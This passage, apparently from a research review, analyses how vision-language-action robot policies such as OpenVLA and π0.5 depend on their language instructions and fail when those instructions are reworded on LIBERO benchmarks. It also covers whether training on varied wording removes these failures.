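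| Policy | Task set | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | Reliance | Points lost to rewording | Rewording loss as a share of wrong-instruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | 1.0 | 4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | 1.6 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.4 | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | 3.0 | – |
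| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | 38.0 | 46% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | 15.6 | 18% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 36.8 | 48% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 19.0 | 35% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | 1.2 | 5% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | gained 1.0 | −2% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.2 | 7% |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | 4.0 | 11% |

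OpenVLA-OFT barely used the instruction on LIBERO-Object, where it fetched the original task's item in 96.4% of attempts even though the instruction named a different one. On LIBERO-Goal, no policy completed the original task with the wrong instruction. OpenVLA needed the correct instruction for nearly all its successes on every task set.

Rewording reduced success only where reliance was high. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a clear drop in success only on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA dropped at least 15 points on every set, although its drop on LIBERO-Long is less certain because it was measured over only 100 attempts.

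Some policies lose nothing when the instruction is reworded partly because they lose little even when given another task's instruction. OpenVLA-OFT loses 1.6 points on LIBERO-Object when given the wrong instruction, so a rewording that is no more harmful can lower its score by at most that much.

The results are therefore more informative where policies rely heavily on the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 must have identified the task from the reworded sentence in most attempts, because they could not identify it from the scene. Ignoring the instruction can't explain their stable performance there. But Li and colleagues kept every object name in their rewordings, so a policy could often succeed by recognising the nouns. The same applies to π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, where the product's name is enough to identify the task. The policy relied on the instruction for 67% of its success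 there but lost nothing from rewording.

There is also some evidence that the policies responded to changes in meaning. Rewordings that one of the researchers judged to change the task lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Goal by 17.3 points, compared with 8.6 points for those judged equivalent. The first figure comes from only about 50 attempts, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the robot could have carried out the wrong instructions. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, it always could. On LIBERO-Object, four of the ten wrong instructions named an object that wasn't in the scene, but excluding them hardly changed the results. On LIBERO-Long, none of the wrong instructions could be carried out, so the test measures how a policy responds to an impossible request. OpenVLA-OFT usually did the task that belonged to the scene.

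It isn't clear why OpenVLA relies on the instruction even when the scene alone identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist and data about the arm's position, so comparing the two policies doesn't isolate the cause. When the image and the instruction both identify the task during training, the loss doesn't determine which one a policy will use.

### Why the published findings seem to conflict

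The same policy can ignore language on one task suite and do much worse on another when the instruction is reworded. Fei and colleagues based much of their argument that models ignore language on OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on LIBERO-Object, where its reliance on language is 2%. LIBERO-Para found large losses from rewording, but it uses only LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT's reliance on language is 100%.

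LIBERO-Plus's own scores support this explanation. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT's success on the rewritten LIBERO-Plus instructions with the reliance that Li and colleagues measured.

| Task set | Reliance on the instruction | Success with LIBERO-Plus rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 2% | 99.0% |
| Long | 8% | 87.0% |
| Spatial | 23% | 80.5% |
| Goal | 100% | 53.2% |

The more the policy relied on the instruction, the lower its success when the instruction was rewritten. These scores may overstate the losses from rewriting, because Fei and colleagues removed test cases that all or most of their baseline models solved. Still, averaging over the four sets makes OpenVLA-OFT look fairly robust, even though it scores barely 50% on the set where it most needs language.

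How much a policy loses when the instruction is reworded depends on how well it copes with new wording, as well as how much it relies on the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both depend completely on the instruction, but OpenVLA lost more than three times as many points when Li and colleagues reworded it.

### The text that LIBERO-Plus added by mistake

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports the effects of an error in LIBERO-Plus that added the benchmark's own settings to the end of most instructions. For example, an instruction to put the alphabet soup in the basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already noticed the error and measured how much it hurt one model's performance. The paper retests ten models on the same scenes with the extra text removed.

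The error affected 8,493 of the benchmark's 10,030 test cases, the same number as those that do not test rewritten language, so the language scores didn't need correcting. But the comparison with other kinds of change may have been unfair. For example, a test of new lighting also tested whether the model could cope with a string of irrelevant numbers.

Fei and colleagues found that language changes had the second-smallest effect. Averaged over the models they tested, the loss was 25.3 points for language, 29.6 for lighting and 29.7 for object layout. If their original comparison contained the same extra text, removing it could change this order. The repaired results don't show whether it would, because the two studies tested different sets of models.

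The repair made little difference to eight of the ten models, whose scores changed by at most 8.2 points on any task set. The other two were SmolVLA, which gained 17.7 to 40.8 points, and a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, which gained 28.4 to 51.7 points. On LIBERO-Plus's Object tasks, the fine-tuned version rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, which took it from 36.5 points behind π0 to 12.4 points ahead.

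Added text lowered success even when it contained no numbers. In a smaller test on 100 Object cases, the fine-tuned SmolVLA succeeded in 62.3% of attempts with repaired instructions, but only 11.3% when the researchers added neutral words to restore the original length. On the ordinary LIBERO-Object tasks, adding two neutral words lowered its success rate by 76.0 points and that of the original SmolVLA by 31.8 points.

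These two models respond strongly to text, even in scenes that reveal the task. Both can also follow a different task's instruction on LIBERO-Goal, but adding two neutral words after the correct instruction lowered their success there by more than 50 points. The extra words did not change what the robot had to do, so the models' sensitivity to text is not evidence that they understand it well.

The other six models tested on ordinary LIBERO-Object tasks were much more stable. With 32 neutral words added, π0.5 lost 16.4 points and the remaining five changed by at most 5.8. But the scene identifies the task in LIBERO-Object, so these models may have recognised the extra words as irrelevant, or they may have made little use of the instruction.

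## Does the policy misread the instruction or fail to carry out the task?

A policy that turns on the stove in nearly every attempt when the instruction is "turn on the stove" has the necessary motor skill. If it fails when the instruction is reworded, it may have made the wrong movement or made the right one badly, for example by missing the knob. The path of the robot's gripper helps distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show where inside the network the error arose.

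### Sorting failures by the path of the gripper

Kim and colleagues sorted the failures on LIBERO-Para this way, using about 143,000 attempts by seven versions of five models. They did the following for each of the ten tasks:

1. They took the position of the gripper throughout each attempt, ignoring its orientation and whether it was open, and reduced the path to 50 points.
2. They averaged the paths of the successful attempts. In LIBERO-Goal these lie close together, so the average is a reasonable picture of how the robot does the task.
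3. They measured how far each path was from this average with dynamic time warping, which can match two similar paths even if the robot moved at different speeds.
4. They used the largest distance among the successful attempts as a threshold. A failure within the threshold counts as an execution failure, because the arm went roughly the right way. A failure beyond it counts as a planning failure.

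| Model | Planning failures, share of attempts | Execution failures, share of attempts | Planning share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 33.7% | 1.6% | 95.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 22.2% | 1.8% | 92.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 49.5% | 4.2% | 92.2% |
| π0.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four sets | 33.0% | 3.3% | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 32.7% | 5.2% | 86.3% |
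| π0.5, vision-language part frozen | 48.4% | 12.5% | 79.5% |

Between 80% and 96% of the failures were therefore planning failures. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because a single unusual success can raise the threshold so that more failures count as execution failures. With stricter thresholds, the share of planning failures was even higher.

The sorting could also err in the other direction. A failed attempt often continues until time runs out, so an arm that misses the bowl and then wanders may end up far from the average path.

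The results with the original wording suggest that the sorting didn't mislabel many execution failures. If it had, we would expect attempts with reworded instructions that stayed near the right path to fail less often than attempts with the original wording, and no model showed this. If rewording affects only the choice of movement, the two failure rates should be about equal. They were 3.3% and 2.4% for π0.5, and 24% and 21% for the version with the frozen vision-language part, so most of that version's execution failures probably had nothing to do with rewording. VLA-Adapter and X-VLA failed in about 8% of attempts near the path, against 2% with the original wording, so unfamiliar words may also have made their movements slightly less accurate.

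"Planning" is only a label for these failures, because the models compute actions directly without first writing a plan. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which also divides robot failures into planning and execution, notes that its labels describe observable behaviour "without establishing internal policy causes". The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' labels, which come from comparing each failed path only with the path for the intended task. A planning failure could therefore mean that the robot did another trained task, made a movement that belongs to no task, or hardly moved.

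### Comparing a rewording with all ten training instructions

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to locate the fault inside the network. They conclude that the language backbone, the pretrained model that processes the instruction, preserves information about the task, but that the part of the network that produces actions then uses it incorrectly.

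Their first test compares the actions that different instructions produce in the same scene:

1. They gave the policy an image from the start of a LIBERO-Goal attempt and a reworded instruction, and recorded the short sequence of actions it produced.
2. They kept the image and recorded the actions for each of the ten training instructions.
3. They subtracted an average action μ from each sequence a and scaled the result to length 1, giving ā = (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖. The distance between two sequences a and b is then ‖ā − b̄‖.
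4. They checked which training instruction produced the closest actions. Retrieval@1 is the share of cases in which it was the instruction for the intended task. Guessing would score 0.1.

They also measured a wrong-task baseline, which is how much the actions change when the policy receives another task's instruction. If a rewording changes the actions much less than this, the actions still partly reflect the intended task.

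| Model | Retrieval@1 | Change from wrong task ÷ change from rewording | Success, training wording | Success, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 2.75 | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 1.87 | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 4.05 | 96% | 90% |

All three models scored far above chance, so rewording an instruction doesn't usually erase the task information. But Retrieval@1 is computed from the actions, so it detects only information that reached the output through both the backbone and the action part. It can't show that information passed through the backbone and was then lost in the action part.

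The scores also average over all cases, which is a problem because the conclusion is about failures. VLA-Adapter's opening actions matched the wrong task in about a third of cases, which could account for most of its failures on reworded instructions. SmolVLA's results fit the conclusion better. Its opening actions matched the right task about half the time, yet it succeeded in only 7% of attempts. Many of its failures must therefore have begun with actions closer to the right task than to any other, though they may still not have been close enough to complete it.

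The rewordings were also easy. Yin and Zhang wrote one per task by hand, and most keep the object names, as in "switch the stove on" and "slide open the cabinet's center drawer". The scores might be much lower if the rewordings used new nouns, which cause most of the drop in scores on LIBERO-Para.

### Replacing the language signal inside VLA-Adapter

VLA-Adapter is convenient for locating the fault because its backbone, a small version of the language model Qwen, is separate from its action network. The action network's 24 blocks use Qwen's output to compute the movement.

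Yin and Zhang ran the policy with a reworded instruction. Just before the last block, they replaced Qwen's output for the rewording with its output for the training instruction and left the other inputs unchanged. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the actions under the two instructions and raised success from 60% to 96%. When they inserted the output for a different task instead, the actions shifted towards that task. The language signal entering the last block evidently has a strong influence on what the robot does.

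However, this intervention doesn't support blaming the action part. Suppose Qwen produced random numbers for every unfamiliar sentence, losing all information about the task. Replacing those numbers with the output for the training instruction would still restore success, because it would supply the missing information. The experiment shows that the action network works when it receives a familiar signal, and that the reworded instruction fails to produce one. If anything, that suggests a problem before the last block.

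Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the information survives. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in Qwen's output that consistently separate training instructions from rewordings. They then removed those directions from Qwen's output on the other two tasks, and repeated this with different groups of tasks. The difference between the actions for the two wordings fell from 0.44 to 0.23, but stayed at 0.44 when they removed 32 random directions instead. In 20 attempts, success rose from 55% to 90%.

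This procedure only removes part of the signal and doesn't insert the right answer, so it could hardly have helped if Qwen's output had contained nothing about the task. The output must have contained information about the task along with some effect of the wording, which disturbed the action network. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the comparison with random directions makes a chance result unlikely.

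It's hard to say whether the fault then lies with Qwen, for producing different signals for equivalent sentences, or with the action network, for being sensitive to the difference. Each task had only one wording in training, so training didn't require the network to ignore differences in wording.

The choice of language encoder seems to matter a lot. Yin and Zhang gave Qwen the fixed sentence "perform the task" and sent the real instruction through T5, a text encoder that doesn't see the image. They trained a new action network on the same ten instructions, with no rewordings. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9%. When they added T5 but also let Qwen read the real instruction, success was only 47.3%. An action network can therefore learn from ten sentences and still handle many others, if the encoder gives it a suitable signal.

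The image also affects how Qwen encodes the sentence. Replacing Qwen's image input with a fixed dummy image raised success from 46.8% to 61.6%, while the robot's main visual input stayed the same. Yin and Zhang's explanation is that encoding words and images together makes the signal less stable, which would put the fault at least as much in the encoding as in the action part.

The other two models gave no comparable result. Replacing the signal at the best single layer removed only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA's actions and 31.3% in π0.5's. Their task information may be spread over many layers, so replacing one leaves the rest intact. Yin and Zhang had also set a stricter test in advance for a breakpoint shared across architectures. At that point, task information had to drop, a replacement had to remove at least half of the difference in actions, and a wrong-task signal had to control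 the actions. No model met all three conditions, so only the VLA-Adapter results support the claim about a single point of failure.

### Changing only the words

Watts and Cui did not change the network but searched for instructions that worked better. For each task, a vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings, the robot tried them in simulation, and the vision-language model used the scores to write the next 16. After three rounds, Watts and Cui retested the best phrasing. For π0.5, they retested it on arrangements that the search had not used.

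For π0.5, the best phrases raised success from 97% to 99% on LIBERO tasks from the fine-tuning data, and from 52% to 66% on other LIBERO tasks. The best phrases made a bigger difference to a version of π0 on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, even though its training had included some rewordings. With the benchmark's own instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that mentioned nouns absent from the training language, but with the best phrases this gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent inability to handle new objects therefore came from how the instructions described them.

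They then had a language model compare the scores of many phrasings and write general rules for rewriting instructions, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Before the robot moved, another model rewrote the instruction once according to these rules. On ten fine-tuned LIBERO tasks that had not contributed to the rules, π0.5's success rate on natural rewordings rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, about the same as with the original wording. Rewriting without the rules did not improve success on these tasks.

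The policy's weights were identical before and after rewriting, so the failures that rewriting fixed were not due to a lack of motor skill. Like the nearest-sentence mapping for BabyAI, the rewriter translated the user's instruction into words that worked. The fault could still have been in either the encoding or the action part of the policy, since familiar words avoid both problems.

Most of the improvement may have come from changing names such as "hot plate" to "stove". That change gained 45 points where it applied, but it applied to only about nine of the 200 test sentences, and Watts and Cui don't say which tasks those nine belonged to. If all nine were among the 100 sentences for fine-tuned tasks, the change added about 4 points to the average for those tasks, nearly the whole gain. Changing "dish" to "plate" gained 24 points where it applied, but changing "onto" to "on" gained only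 2.5.

The rules made no measurable difference on ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data. π0.5 fails about half of its attempts at such tasks even with the original wording. Many of those failures probably come from a lack of training on the task, although the phrase search shows that wording still matters for some of them.

### Which kind of key fits the errors?

A policy might use the whole sentence as a key, use individual words as keys, or understand some of the language and fail on some instructions more than others. The table compares these possibilities with results from several policies.

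| Result | Whole-sentence key | Slot-wise key | Partial understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 always succeeds with "switch on the stove" | Does not fit | Fits, if "stove" selects the task | Fits |
| π0.5 succeeds in 2% of attempts with "switch on the hot plate" | Fits | Fits | Fits only if understanding is very uneven |
| OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 90% of attempts when the nouns stay the same and 42% when they change | Does not fit | Mostly fits | Fits |
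| OpenVLA loses 48 points when the sentence is restructured but keeps its nouns | Fits | Fits, if the position of words matters | Fits |
| π0 does 39 points better with "pepsi" than with "soda", though "pepsi" never occurred in its training instructions | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

A pure whole-sentence key can't explain the first result, because "switch on the stove" would tell the policy no more than any other new sentence. A looser version could explain it if the policy treats a new sentence like the training sentence with the most similar encoding, which for "switch on the stove" would probably be "turn on the stove".

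OpenVLA comes closest to this looser version. Li and colleagues found that its performance dropped less on rewordings whose embeddings were more similar to the training instruction, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.21 for OpenVLA-OFT and about zero for π0.5, but those two policies' performance dropped little in most of the tests, so there was less variation to explain. Differences between the kinds of rewording account for part of OpenVLA's correlation.

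OpenVLA does poorly even at matching similar sentences. Li and colleagues used a separate program to choose the nearest training instruction for each restructured LIBERO-Spatial sentence, and it chose wrongly for a quarter of them. If OpenVLA had been given the program's choices, it should have succeeded in about 64% of attempts, but it succeeded in 38% when given the restructured sentences directly.

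OpenVLA-OFT looks more like a policy that uses words as task identifiers. LIBERO-Goal has only one name for each object, so training on it teaches the policy no other noun for the stove or the bowl. In the results from Kim and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's success drops sharply when a rewording replaces the object's name, while success for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 declines more gradually as the wording becomes less direct. The 42% success rate with new nouns is weak evidence against this interpretation, because other words can sometimes identify the task. For example, only the stove can be turned on in LIBERO-Goal, so "turn on" is enough to identify that task.

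However, the keys can't depend strictly on fixed word positions. "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" moves nearly every word of the training instruction, but across the seven model versions, success on rewordings of this type was still about 80% when the nouns stayed the same. Either a policy that reacted to "middle" or "drawer" anywhere in the sentence or one that understood the sentence could achieve this.

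π0's results are hard to explain with any learned list of keys. Its fine-tuning instructions never included "pepsi", so its success with that word must draw on what it learned about language and images before fine-tuning. But this knowledge affects the robot's movements very unreliably. Watts and Cui found that changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, although the capital letter does not change the meaning. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

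Partial understanding fits every result in the table, partly because it predicts so little in advance. The robot's paths in failed attempts could provide a stronger test. If a policy matches whole sentences, its planning failures should often follow the path of another training task, the one whose instruction is most similar to the rewording. If it uses words as keys, replacing a noun should often leave the rest of the movement intact, so that the robot picks up the right bowl but takes it to the wrong place. Kim and colleagues already have the paths for this comparison, including those of successful attempts at all ten tasks.

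## Does training on varied wording remove the failure?

If templates make a policy fail on reworded instructions, then varying only the wording in training should reduce the failure. It does for tasks the policy has practised, and in the best-controlled experiment it removed nearly all of the drop in performance. But other policies trained on varied wording still fail on some rewordings, and one goes from frequent success to near-total failure when a single word in the instruction changes.

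### The same demonstrations with other sentences

Li and colleagues further trained the OpenVLA policy for LIBERO-Spatial on the same demonstrations. They kept the recorded actions but replaced every instruction with a rewording chosen at random from 21 per task. A language model wrote the rewordings in three styles: natural rephrasings, versions that swap only some words, and sentences with a new structure. A control policy received the same extra training with the original instructions.

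The extra training was short, at 2,000 steps of eight examples each. Those 16,000 examples are less than a third of one pass through the roughly 53,000 recorded steps, so each rewording came up about 76 times.

The table shows how many points success changed when a policy received a rewording instead of the training instruction. The varied-wording policy had trained on the "familiar" rewordings but not on the "withheld" ones.

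| Policy and task set | Rewordings tested | Before extra training | Control | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, first run | familiar | −38.0 | −32.0 | +2.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, first run | withheld | −28.0 | −26.4 | +2.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, second run | familiar | −38.0 | −36.8 | −2.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, second run | withheld | −28.0 | −27.6 | +0.8 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | familiar | −36.8 | −43.6 | −4.0 |
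| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | familiar | −10.4 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | withheld | −8.0 | −7.2 | −2.0 |

The control makes this experiment persuasive. Extra training on the original sentences left most of the loss in place, so the new sentences must have removed it. The small changes in the last column are all within the margin of error.

Success on the familiar rewordings is weak evidence that the policy can handle new language, because it could have memorised all 210 of them. The withheld rewordings are a better test. They are more conversational, with polite openings and additions such as "could you do that". The varied-wording policy succeeded on 83.6% of them, up from 57.6% before the extra training. However, they were also easier than the familiar ones for the original policy. The same language model wrote both sets, and Li and colleagues did not collect any wordings from people.

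A policy could also become robust to rewording by ignoring the instruction. The wrong-instruction test rules this out here. When given another task's instruction, the retrained OpenVLA completed the original task in 2.8% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial and never on LIBERO-Goal, so its reliance on the instruction stayed at 97% and 100%, respectively.

The extra training may have slightly lowered the policies' success on the original instructions. OpenVLA fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, but the control also fell, to 82.8%, so the varied wording probably didn't cause the drop. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 100% to 96.8%, and its control fell about as much.

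When the extra training began, OpenVLA's prediction error on the same recordings was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a rewording. The original training loss had not included the error on reworded instructions. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing the model directly for predicting different actions for the two wordings, but this did not measurably improve on training with varied wording alone.

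### Typing errors and new names for objects

The retrained policy handled the styles it had been trained on. On LIBERO-Spatial, the loss of 14.8 points from swapped words became a gain of 0.8, and the loss of 48.0 points from restructured sentences shrank to 2.4.

Typos and unusual capitalization are a harder test because the training data contained neither. Training on other kinds of variation still cut the loss they caused from 28.8 points to 6.8. The remaining loss is the largest for any kind of rewording tested, though Li and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

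The experiment doesn't use new names for objects in training or testing, so it doesn't show whether the retrained policy would recognise "hot plate" as a name for the stove.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, did include new names for objects. They trained a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters on 20 rewordings of each of LIBERO's 40 instructions, with changes such as "cooktop" for "stove" and "dark bowl" for "black bowl". Each training example had an 80% chance of using a rewording instead of the original instruction.

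To measure the effect, they trained a version without the rewordings and left everything else the same. It succeeded on 74.6% of trials with the rewritten instructions of LIBERO-Plus's Spatial tasks, compared with 86.9% for the version trained with the rewordings. Success under the other six kinds of change, such as new lighting, hardly differed between the two versions. We would expect this if the rewordings taught the model something about language rather than about the tasks in general.

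The 12.3-point gap is probably real, though each version had only one training run. It may understate the benefit, because LIBERO-Spatial depends less on the instruction than LIBERO-Goal does. The model also writes a short plan before it acts, so the rewordings may have helped it write the right plan more than they changed how it moves.

New language still caused failures after training on the rewordings. A version of the model trained for longer succeeded in 98.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal's own instructions. On the LIBERO-Plus versions, it scored between 95.6% and 100% at the first four difficulty levels, but 66.5% at the hardest. On the long tasks, success at the hardest level was 42.5%, compared with 92.0% on the original benchmark. Lee and colleagues did not check whether their training rewordings kept the meaning of the originals.

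### A single template against varied captions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context VLA*, report a comparison that looks like a direct test of templates:

| Wording in training | Original instructions | Reworded instructions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 95.8% | 77.2% | 18.6 |
| Varied | 97.4% | 94.6% | 2.8 |

However, training varied the wording of written captions given to the policy, not the wording of the instructions. The system, built on OpenVLA-OFT, provides these captions at key moments in each attempt. An object detector and a depth estimator locate the gripper and the relevant objects, and a program puts this information into words. One policy always received it in the same template, while the other received it in any of 24 forms. The test then reworded the task instructions, using unseen synonyms for objects.

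The benefit therefore carried over from captions to instructions. This makes sense because the varied captions use several names for the same object, such as "mug" and "cup", so they train the policy on the kind of synonym that appears in a reworded instruction.

The captions also varied in content, not only in wording. Some give exact pixel positions, some say only that the mug is "lower-right", and some include the locations of other objects. This variety may have made the policy depend less on any one part of its input, which could help it with unfamiliar sentences for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

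The two policies may also differ in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning. The 97.4% comes from the complete system, which had a final stage of it. According to the description of a later experiment, the single-template result came from retraining only the earlier stage. With varied captions, that stage scored 95.6% on the original instructions, almost the same as with the single template. Reinforcement learning could therefore explain the small gap on the original wording, but probably not the 17-point gap on the rewordings.

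The 94.6% also depends on the detector, so it doesn't measure the policy's language understanding alone. The detector searches for the objects named in the instruction, so it can locate a "cup" even if the policy was never trained on the word, and the caption then gives the policy the cup's location. Both versions get this help, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but a policy without such a detector might do worse.

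### How many wordings are enough?

Yang and colleagues repeated the caption experiment with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 forms. Success on the original instructions was close to its maximum with only a few forms, but success on rewordings kept rising until about 24. A researcher who looked only at the standard score would have had little reason to use more than a few.

Other results don't establish how many wordings are enough. CALVIN's policies trained on about eleven human wordings per task and still lost 17 to 35 points on the first instruction. Fine-tuning the BabyAI agent on 2,048 human instructions raised its success by only 3 points. How well the policy's encoder already handles the language also seems to matter.

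In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) trained policies on LIBERO-Goal in English and Greek, with one wording per task in each language. The Greek wordings came from a language model. When a different language model translated the same instructions, success fell by 23.3 points, averaged over three training runs. Training on seven Greek wordings per task, with the same overall share of Greek, roughly halved this loss.

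More surprisingly, the same policies lost just 3.9 points when the English instructions were restructured, although they had learned only one English wording per task. They lost an average of 4.7 points on another set, in which seven of the ten instructions had a new noun, such as "hob" for "stove" or "cupboard" for "cabinet".

A single training sentence per task therefore doesn't always lead to a large loss. These policies process the instruction with a frozen, pretrained model of eight billion parameters. That model presumably handles English much better than Greek, so it can make up for narrow training data in English but not in Greek. Freezing the pretrained part isn't enough to prevent a large loss, since π0.5 with a frozen vision-language part lost 39.5 points on LIBERO-Para. The English test is small, with one rewording per task in each set.

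The Greek scores can vary widely between training runs. With the same recipe and one Greek wording per task, success on the Greek training sentences was 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The English scores stayed within one point of each other. Researchers who compare two recipes with one run each could easily mistake such variation for an effect of wording.

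### Large swings after varied training

The main contrary evidence comes from Watts and Cui, who tested a π0 model that had been fine-tuned on rephrasings of each task to make it less sensitive to language. Removing "purple" from "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" still lowered success from 69% to 8%. Adding "black" to "keyboard" raised success by 42 points, adding "yellow" to "plate" lowered it by 22, and replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered it by 19. Watts and Cui found statistically significant differences between wordings in 16 of 20 tasks.

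These examples don't show that the varied wording failed to help. Watts and Cui estimate that it raised success on naturally phrased requests by a fifth. They searched for the largest gaps only in the policy trained on rephrasings, so we don't know whether the gaps would have been larger in a policy trained without rephrasings.

Watts and Cui's average results are easier to compare with those of Li and colleagues. On 12 tasks, π0 succeeded in 36.1% of attempts with the benchmark's instructions and 26.0% with natural rewordings from a vision-language model. Watts and Cui also collected 363 requests from people, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult or a robot to do it. With these requests, π0 succeeded in 23.0% of attempts. It lost 28% of its successes with the model's rewordings and 36% with people's requests, while the retrained OpenVLA lost almost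 none.

Part of the difference between 61 points and almost zero comes from how the researchers looked for failures. Watts and Cui searched for the worst cases, while Li and colleagues averaged over 30 rewordings with about eight attempts each. If the retrained OpenVLA had failed completely on one of the 30, its average would have fallen by less than 3 points, well within the margin of error. Nobody has searched for that policy's worst cases.

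However, the averages also differ, and the difference in tasks is a likely reason. Li and colleagues tested the ten tasks whose wordings they had varied. The policy only had to match each rewording to one of ten familiar behaviours, and the rewordings kept the names of the objects. Seven of π0's 12 tasks involve nouns that never occur in its training instructions, and training on many wordings of "put the carrot on the plate" gives a policy no practice with the word "keyboard".

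π0 was also less reliable to begin with. When a policy completes a task only a third of the time, a small change in its movement can decide whether it grasps the object, so a word with a slight influence on the arm could have a large effect on the score.

The two benchmarks also judge success differently. LIBERO counts a task as complete if the goal holds at any moment before time runs out, whereas Watts and Cui checked π0's tasks at the 60th frame, so a wording that only slowed the robot could look like a failure. When they counted success at any moment in their comparison of rewriting methods, all the scores rose by similar amounts, so timing probably isn't the main explanation. They don't report this check for the single-word gaps.

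The number and style of the wordings could matter too, but Watts and Cui don't describe the rephrasings in π0's training in enough detail to compare them with OpenVLA's 21 per task.

### More keys or real interpretation?

The retrained OpenVLA can't just have stored 210 sentences as separate labels, because it also succeeded on sentences outside that set. But it might treat each new sentence like the most similar one from training. With 21 examples per task, the right task will usually include a similar sentence.

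Li and colleagues used a program to match each withheld LIBERO-Spatial sentence to the nearest of the ten original instructions, and it picked the right task for 88.6% of the sentences. If the retrained policy had followed the program's choices, it should have succeeded in about 72% of attempts. It actually succeeded in 83.6%, so it did better than matching against ten sentences would allow. Matching against all 210 sentences might do as well as the policy, and the published sentences are enough to check this.

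Some of the training rewordings may also have taught the policy to perform the original task when the instruction described a different one. One of the researchers judged that many of the rewordings changed the task, yet the training paired them with demonstrations of the original. On LIBERO-Spatial, the retrained policy's success rate with those rewordings was only 1.9 points below its rate with the original instructions, compared with a difference of 40.2 points for the control.

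The retrained policy did what training had paired with each sentence, as we would expect if it had simply learned more sentences as task identifiers. If the judgements are right, it should often have done something else. However, the judgements were strict about how a sentence identifies the right bowl, and Li and colleagues say that their data can't show whether the policy has become insensitive to real changes of task.

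Withholding one kind of rewording from training would be a stronger test than withholding individual sentences. Suppose the training sentences vary in their verbs and structure but always call the stove a "stove", and the test uses "hob". A policy that succeeds must be using what it learned about the word before its robot training. If it fails, the varied wording has probably made it tolerant only of the kinds of change in its training. LIBERO-Para already labels its rewordings by kind, so researchers could leave out of training every instruction that renames an object. The typing-error test is the closest result so far, but most misspelt words still look much like the originals.

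A policy could also succeed on a withheld kind of rewording because it has become tolerant of almost any change to a sentence. The test therefore also needs sentences that look like a training instruction but ask for something else, such as "turn off the stove" when the training instruction was "turn on the stove". A policy that interprets instructions should turn the stove on when told to "turn on the hob" and off when told to "turn off the stove". A policy that only matches sentences loosely to training instructions would turn it on in both cases.

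Researchers should also record what the robot does when it fails. Kirouane and colleagues checked all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks at the end of each attempt for one of their policies. The policy never completed another task when it failed on an English instruction, but it did in 82% of its failures on Greek instructions. When told in Greek to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, it put the bowl there in eight attempts, which was the right destination but the wrong object. The policy had been trained on these sentences, which suggests that even a familiar instruction can work as a key for only part of a task.
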